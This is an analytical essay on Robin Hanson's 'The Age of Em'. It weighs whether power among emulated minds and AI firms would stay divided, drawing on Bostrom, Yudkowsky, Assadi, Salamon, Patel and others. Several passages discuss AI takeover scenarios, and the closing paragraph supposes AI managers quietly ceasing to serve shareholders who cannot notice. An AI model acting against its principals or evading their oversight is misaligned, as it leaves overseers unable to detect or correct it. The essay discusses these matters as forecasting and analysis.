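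Bostrom gives three reasons why a market might not support playful minds even if some people value them. Richer and more productive rivals might rob those people or get laws passed in their own favour. Those people's values might also change. And if a million people want such minds to exist in the distant future, each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

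Bostrom's singleton could be a dictator or a government, but it could also be a stable alliance of leading powers or a shared moral code that people enforce on each other. It could leave most purely productive minds alone, as long as they didn't push out the eudaemonic ones. Bostrom also considers a war between the two kinds, in which some eudaemonic minds might join the winning side in return for a permanent guarantee of safety. The winning alliance would then be a singleton itself.

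Bostrom makes a strong argument about what steering evolution requires. Hanson accepts much of it, and he also thinks that only worldwide control could stop selection. But Bostrom concedes that he doesn't know whether the default future is bad, and that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, so his argument doesn't settle what anyone should do now.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on wanting one

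Yudkowsky (2008), in *Singletons Rule OK*, didn't understand why Hanson was so wary of winner-take-all technologies, because he found the alternative, a future without a singleton, abhorrent. He argued that many independent powers able to attack each other would waste enormous resources on defence. They would also race to seize and use up the resources of space, a danger Hanson himself had written about.

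Yudkowsky's other reason was that any future that successfully bans slavery or child abuse must have some way to stop people from doing certain things with their computers. Otherwise, a sadist could hold a vast number of minds captive and fend off every rescuer. Ems would face this danger directly, since a thief who steals a copy needs only hardware and privacy to abuse it.

He also said that if AI turned out not to improve itself fast enough to take over, he would want uploads to set up a shared operating system with a constitution and a majority vote controlling its highest level of access. The em world would then have a singleton that its residents had agreed to.

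Hanson conceded that it was "not obvious that we would not want a singleton" if people could choose the kind, but he worried about how someone would bring one about. He wrote that a project announcing that its AI will take over the world sounds as though it is declaring total war on everybody else. Yudkowsky answered that he tolerated dissent, cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket, and had not yet stabbed anyone, as he would expect to happen in a total war.

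Hanson then compared the project to a person about to step on an ant. The person may not think of this as war, but could be badly hurt if he announces the plan and underestimates the ant. If new AIs can't take over easily, projects that promise a takeover could start serious conflicts for nothing. Hanson added that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he shared Yudkowsky's assumptions. James Miller, commenting on the post, thought the two were mostly talking about different periods, with Hanson describing the years after the first ems and Yudkowsky the world after an intelligence explosion.

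Hanson's reply is a good reason to distrust anyone who tries to become the singleton. It doesn't address the waste or the captive minds, and it is a weak objection to the shared constitution, which wouldn't need a conqueror.

### Futures that almost nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers when the two groups fought. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Assadi doesn't say that such a future has to be bad. Most people now wouldn't want to undo farming, even though few hunter-gatherers would have voted for it.

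He thinks there are more ways to avoid an evolutionary future than Bostrom's argument suggests. Besides a world government, he considers strong coordination between independent powers and technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If none of these appears, he finds it hard to see what would stop competition from deciding the outcome. Leaving aside extinction, someone who sees a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 70% chance that defence won't be strong enough either should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 25% or more. To get below 1%, they would have to be nearly 80% confident in each safeguard.

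Bostrom's singleton can be an alliance, so coordination is closer to his proposal than it first looks. Assadi's best example is a fishing community in Alanya, Turkey, where licensed fishers drew lots for fishing places, moved along one place a day and policed each other. Larger powers would find it harder to check on their rivals. He describes a 2015 programming contest to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked honest but could be fooled. The winning program accepted objects with very little nuclear material. Shulman's treaty between clans relies on inspectors running in a program that anyone can read, but the contest shows that experts can read a program and miss a deliberate flaw.

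Strong defence is an exception to Bostrom's claim that only a singleton can protect against the effects of unrestrained competition. Assadi points to the Andaman Islanders, whom the sea shielded from farming peoples until the farmers had good enough ships. Long travel times might protect an em city in the same way, letting its residents enjoy themselves without worrying about how fast others grew. But after a year, a city that spent half its output on play would be 1/64 the size of a hard-working rival, so its defences would have to be extremely strong.

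Assadi also warns against rushing to create a world government. He quotes Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without being overtaken, because there would be no outside world. Hanson similarly worries that a world government would rot without competitors. Assadi adds that if competition drives history, people should doubt how much their own good decisions can change its course.

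In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes and take part in culture. As AI replaces people, these institutions may respond less to what people want, even if no AI ever seizes power. Hanson's humans, who earn nothing from work and live on their investments, would be in a similar position. They could lose their influence even while dozens of clans and cities kept competing, so divided power alone wouldn't protect them.

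### What reviewers found missing

The book's first academic review, Baum's *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), was largely admiring. Baum welcomed the use of current social science in a field that physical scientists, computer scientists and philosophers usually dominate. He called the book by far the most detailed description of an em world, in a passage Hanson reprinted in *Baum on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias. But Baum read the book as claiming that the em takeover would be good and that people should pursue it, and he found that argument unpersuasive. Hanson presents the book as a forecast, so this objection, even if correct, doesn't affect its prediction of many competing powers. Baum's other point, that different authors would reach different conclusions about the same topic, does affect that prediction, because another social scientist could start from the same emulations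 and find a cartel or an empire more plausible than a competitive market.

Other complaints concern only whether the em world would be good. In *The Guardian*, Steven Poole called it a "hellish cyberworld", though he praised the book's "brilliantly weird extrapolations". The sociologist Steve Fuller objected to Hanson's picture of humans living as if in wildlife sanctuaries, calling it "trans-species paternalism". Humans may have good reason to resent living that way, but this has no bearing on whether the ems would have one ruler or many.

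Caplan complained on Econlib that only about 2% of the book is about biological humans. He wrote that if Hanson were really neutral about whether ems are conscious, about half the book should have been about humans. He thought the forecast was very bright for humans, and he asked why anyone should think a mere simulation was conscious. If he is right that ems aren't conscious, their hardship isn't a moral problem, but they would still work, multiply and compete.

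The Age of Em says little about humans, and this gap matters especially for the balance of power. When the first ems arrive, humans own most of the world's wealth and run all of its governments, so they decide who may copy whom and whether a state takes over the leading project. This puts them in the best position to keep power divided or to concentrate it.

Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times*, whom Hanson quotes in *FT Reviews Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, found him "most tentative and brief" on some of the most profound questions. She considered this reasonable because he limits the book to what he can predict, but thought that saying so little about rights and morality left a gap. Rights also affect who holds power, since a law that let people own ems would let one buyer collect the best clans.

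Alexander's objection to the book's dismissal of a local intelligence explosion bears most directly on whether power stays divided. He was a little offended that, in a book full of strange ideas, Hanson mocked only this one. He thought it no weirder for one group's AI to improve itself suddenly than for most of civilisation to pass from humans to ems within a year or two.

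## Whether the argument survives if AI comes before emulation

Hanson's account of clans, wages and cities assumes that an employer who wants a capable mind has to run a copy of a person. If other software can already do the same work on less hardware when the first ems arrive, few employers will want ems, and power will depend on who owns that software. Hanson therefore has to assume that other AI is less than halfway to human level at that point.

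### How much time ems need

The table keeps Hanson's figures of twenty doublings to human-level AI and one month for the em economy to double, but varies how far other AI has come. The last column shows how much time an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience.

| How far other AI has come when ems arrive | Doublings left | Calendar time | Time for a fast em |
|---|---|---|---|
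| 50% | 10 | 10 months | about 830 years |
| 90% | 2 | 2 months | about 170 years |
| 99% | 0.2 | 6 days | about 17 years |

Hanson couldn't see how the first em project would get much more than a year ahead of the next. If other AI is 90% of the way to matching ems, it catches up after two months, when the first project may still have no rival. The economy would then never reach the equilibrium in which a thousand clans compete.

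### Whether ems would build their successors

Even ten doublings may be too many, because ems could do AI research. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon called emulation "not a stable state". If human researchers can design a human-level AI, ems can design one faster, so emulation leads either to other AI or to a permanent halt in research. People could also improve ems by trial and error. The brain looks like tangled code, but evolution improved it by trying variations, and engineers could do the same and immediately copy whatever worked. A single clan might also take over, by outcompeting the others or by hacking, and then invent powerful AI.

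Salamon listed four stable outcomes: totalitarian rule, an intelligence explosion that people control, one they don't control, and human extinction. She did not include a world of many competing powers. She expected that if ems competed for a while, they could lose what they value, for the reasons Bostrom gives.

She still thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances. By her account, the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building the atomic bomb. If a project had that lead and its ems ran a thousand times faster than humans, they would have four thousand years of their own time to design safety measures. This would help safety if the project is careful, but it would also threaten the balance of power, because a group with that much time to prepare before anyone else has an em is unlikely to end up as one competitor among many.

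Hanson has answered a more extreme version of this argument, in which other AI follows ems within hours. *Researcher Returns Diminish* gives the calculation behind that version. Suppose a million ems, each a hundred times as good as an average researcher, work on AI at a million times human speed. If only a thousand average researchers worked on it before, progress would be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of research would take a tenth of a second.

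He objects that a million ems at that speed need as much hardware as a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. He also points out that progress rises more slowly than the number of researchers, and in some measured cases roughly with the square root of that number.

The square root rule alone wouldn't leave time for an em era. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at 316,000 times the original speed, three centuries of research take a little over eight hours. The cost of hardware matters more. If the project can afford only a million average researchers at human speed, a thousand times the original number, progress is about 32 times faster under the square root rule. Three centuries of research then take more than nine years, far longer than Hanson expects the whole em era to last.

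Hanson concedes that researchers might learn something useful for AI by inspecting ems, but he doubts that this would even double the rate of progress. He expects slower improvement in computer hardware to offset any such gain. He also thinks much of the em economy's growth would come from making more ems, which doesn't bring other AI any closer. If only half of the growth came from innovation, the ten remaining economic doublings would become twenty.

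This is a good reply if other AI is centuries away, but not if it is only a few years away when the first em arrives, because then even ordinary human researchers would soon build it. One reader commented under the post that it was "past time to declare that this post has aged badly".

### What AI researchers told Hanson

Hanson got his figure of two to four centuries by asking people. His 2012 post *AI Progress Estimate* describes his return to a conference on probability in AI, a field he had worked in two decades earlier. He guessed that the field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in those twenty years, without speeding up. Several others who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked experts he met elsewhere the same question and added their answers to the post. These are some of their answers.

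| Field | Who answered, and when | Distance covered in twenty years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | steady |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | steady |
| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | not given |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | speeding up |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | slowing |
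| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | speeding up for five years |

At 5% every twenty years, the whole distance to human-level AI (HLAI) takes 400 years, and at 10% it takes 200. Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick only the areas that had happened to do well. This was sensible, but it left out fields that didn't exist then. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* discusses this problem and compares Hanson's sample of about fifteen experts with a larger survey from 2016. The same arithmetic gives 372 years for Hanson's sample and 36 for the larger one.

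The arithmetic also assumes that each twenty years brings the same amount of progress. If computing power doubles every two years, another 400 years would multiply it by 10 to the power of 60. Hanson thinks better algorithms mostly follow from better hardware, so his estimate seems to imply that human-level AI needs something like that much more computing. That is hard to believe, since a few pounds of brain tissue are enough for human intelligence. The researchers' percentages would more likely have risen faster and faster as computers improved.

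### What has happened since

The best demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. Commercial models now do this far more reliably, and it is hard to name a language task from 2012 on which most people still beat the best of them.

It is less clear how close they are to doing a whole job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel argued from AI companies' sales that models still had far to go. Companies can't easily tell which people will be good hires, but they can copy a model they have already tested. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel expected companies to spend trillions on models if they were as capable. He estimated that the AI laboratories' sales were about ten thousand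 times too low for that to be the case.

Sales have since risen very fast. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026) cites this growth and a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI as evidence that human-level AI is closer. It also covers AI's continuing difficulty in running a business. According to a post announcing the episode, models could complete programming tasks that take a professional a full day, and Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised rate of 8,400%.

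The book's assumption that AI will be less than halfway to human level when the first human em arrives now looks wrong. It's unclear exactly how far AI still has to go, but the largest brain anyone has completely mapped is a fruit fly's, so AI would have to stall for a very long time for the assumption to hold.

### Hanson's second defence

By July 2019 Hanson had a defence that didn't need this assumption. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he asks why some new technologies replace old ones almost completely and others don't. Asphalt carries most road traffic, and air conditioning cools most buildings in rich, hot places. But people still walk, wear wool and build with wood, long after cars, synthetic fibres and steel arrived. Hanson thinks an old technology lasts when it has many uses and the new one's advantage varies a lot between them.

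Mental work is so varied that Hanson expects people to keep some of it for a long time. He worries about hardware, because computer chips keep improving while human brains stay the same, and this gives computers a growing advantage in every kind of work. Ems would remove that advantage because they could run on the same chips as other software. He therefore expects ems to win back many jobs that humans had recently lost to computers. He thinks the book would still be a useful guide if ems earned only 10% of world income. He put the chance that it would be a useful guide at 80%, up from what he said was 5% in the book, and offered to bet on it at even odds.

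Ems would compete directly with other AI because both would run on the same hardware. Suppose running an em at human speed costs $1 an hour, and another program can review contracts equally well on hardware that costs five cents an hour. The owner of the em's hardware could run twenty copies of that program instead. Ems would keep only the jobs in which they get more done per dollar of computing, and nobody yet knows how much computing an em would need.

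Hanson expects ems to keep many jobs because of a theory about software. He thinks brains are unusually well integrated, while people build artificial software from separate modules, which makes it quicker to write but also quicker to decay. The theory fits the hand-written programs of the past. But a large language model is one network that learns its abilities together from data, so it looks more like Hanson's description of a brain than like ordinary software.

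People may also prefer to deal with someone who has a human mind. One commenter doubted that this would protect many jobs, because cash machines took over much of bank clerks' work even though the clerks had relationships with their customers.

Even if Hanson is right about the jobs, his defence doesn't save the argument about power. The defence needs ems to earn a tenth of the world's income, but competition between a thousand clans for that tenth wouldn't stop one company from controlling the rest. To rule that out, Hanson relies on his older argument, which doesn't involve ems, that no single team will suddenly invent a general AI.

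Hanson is still interested in the subject. The Foresight Institute, which promotes research on future technologies, lists a talk by him with the same title as the book at its 2026 meeting in Puerto Rico.

### How close emulation is

In autumn 2025, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimated in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on emulating brains. They count three tasks as part of this work: recording what neurons do in a living brain, mapping how they connect, and building a model that behaves the same way.

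Mapping has advanced fastest. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, of the roundworm *C. elegans* (302 neurons) and several adult fruit flies (about 140,000 neurons each). They have also imaged whole brains of young zebrafish in enough detail to see the connections, but were still correcting errors in the maps. The cost per neuron has fallen from around $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish, largely because of faster microscopes and AI that traces neurons.

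At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Doing it for $1 billion would require a further drop of more than 8,000-fold, to about one cent per neuron. Human neurons are also much larger than a zebrafish's and have more complicated shapes, so people would have more errors to correct.

Recording is further behind, as nobody has yet recorded every signal of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even a worm's. This limits the models. Worm models reproduce only some specific behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce only the known activity of some circuits. Computers have run networks nearly the size of a human brain, but with very simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish such simulations from emulations, which behave as the original does for the same internal reasons. In their example, a language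 model trained on someone's diary is asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. It would probably make one up, while an emulation would either remember it or report that it didn't.

The hardest remaining problem is working out how a neuron behaves from a map of its structure. Nobody knows which biological details matter, so any date for a human em is still a guess. That difficulty fits Hanson's 2008 guess that cell models would take longest, in which case the first ems would arrive with the least warning.

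Better AI will probably bring emulation closer, as it already has by tracing neurons. Salamon considered a path where people use partly controlled AI to develop emulation, then use ems to build better AI. She also pointed out that faster computers, better scans and better models of neurons would help people build brain-like AI, so work on emulation might bring other AI forward even more. In either case, the first ems would arrive in an economy where somebody already owns powerful AI, and that owner might well own the ems too.

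### What AI workers share with ems

If AI comes first, Hanson's wage argument still works, and it no longer has to assume that some people are willing to be copied. A company can keep running more copies of a language model until the price of their work falls close to the cost of computing.

The price also has to cover training, which matters much more for AI than for ems. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on a model that does 50 billion hours of work before a better one replaces it. Training adds ten cents to each hour. A rival that spends as much but sells a tenth as many hours has to recover a dollar an hour. Big developers therefore have a lasting cost advantage that big clans didn't have, since many clans can afford to train an em as a lawyer. The advantage is smaller if rivals can build a nearly equal model for much less by copying what has worked for the leader.

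Hanson's case for a thousand clans applies poorly to AI. He could count on billions of living people, each with a different set of talents, and each new scan could add a competitor. AI developers have no such supply of minds. Somebody has to pay for each new model, and one general model can already do the work of many occupations. Hanson's other reasons for variety, such as the awkwardness of meeting another copy of yourself at work, apply only to minds with human feelings.

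Hanson's main argument against large superorganisms is that specialised copies can't combine what they have learned. This argument is also weaker for AI. Engineers can already adjust a language model's internal numbers directly and train one model on another's output, so they may eventually be able to pool the skills of many copies.

Hanson's argument for dense cities depends on human reaction times. AI programs that exchange written messages can tolerate delays, so their owners are freer to put data centres where power is cheap.

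### A few developers instead of a thousand clans

Hanson's thousand equal clans would score 10 on the concentration index, and a monopoly would score 10,000. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 has counted as highly concentrated since 2023.

The largest AI developers are private companies, so their sales are uncertain. Reuters (2026), citing one source, reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). The Business Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's was above $40 billion in August (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). The table uses $65 billion and $40 billion for the two companies and tries three invented figures for everyone else.

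| Sales of all other developers | Index | Equal sellers with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 5,280 | 1.9 |
| One rival with $25 billion | about 3,820 | 2.6 |
| 21 rivals with $5 billion each | about 1,440 | 7 |

Even in the last row, which favors the small firms, the market is 144 times as concentrated as Hanson's equal clans. The index would be lower if it covered every company that uses AI in its products, but most of those companies rent models from the few that make them.

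The market is highly concentrated, but no company has a settled lead yet. At the end of September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure that would put OpenAI level with Anthropic or ahead of it if Anthropic's revenue had not changed since July. On that assumption, the concentration index for those two companies alone would have fallen from about 5,280 to about 5,010 while the leader changed. This suggests real rivalry between a few companies, which is closer to the two competitors that Hanson's wage formula needs than to the thousand clans that his account of em politics needs.

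Some companies also publish their models so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Like the ems who let anyone copy them, these models limit what other sellers can charge. They do less to limit a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research.

### Firms that can copy themselves

Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes firms in which every worker and manager is an AI. He gave this picture a 25% chance of being roughly right. A firm could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which could check every product and answer every customer. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central copy, because one good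 decision could be worth billions.

He takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, whom nobody can copy, so even a very good company can't reproduce what makes it good. AI firms could, and so could em firms, since Hanson expects ems to copy whole teams together. That weakens Hanson's comparison with industrial economies, whose firms couldn't copy themselves.

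Patel expects much larger firms, because copies of one AI can coordinate easily, but he doesn't think one firm must take over the whole economy. A firm needs an outside test of whether its internal plans work, and market profits and losses provide one. A firm with no competitors could drift away from what its customers want without noticing. This argument doesn't depend on the workers being human, and it resembles Hanson's worry that a world government would rot.

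It is a reason to think a giant firm would do worse in the long run, but it doesn't rule out the firm taking over first. The firm would still own everything while it declined, and its owners could use their political power to keep new competitors out. Patel himself says the balance may shift towards larger firms as AI improves.

He also expects competition to move from workers to ideas. Tesla's rivals could hire or copy engineers as good as Tesla's, but they couldn't get its self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data that trained it without stealing them. Data like this could sustain several firms, each hard to challenge in its own industry.

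### Who owns the copies

Hanson's hope that ems will respect human property rests on em clans owning property themselves. A copy of an AI model owns nothing, and payment for its work goes to the company that runs it or to the developer that rents it out. If AI workers replace people, the gains go to the owners of models and hardware, and to customers who pay less, rather than to thousands of clans.

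Those owners are still human, at least at first. A law that protects their property also protects everyone else's, so people with savings might be safer than they would be among ems who have drifted away from them. But Patel notes that a firm's AI managers would know everything about the business, while its shareholders would know no more than they do now. The shareholders would then have trouble noticing if the managers stopped acting in their interest.
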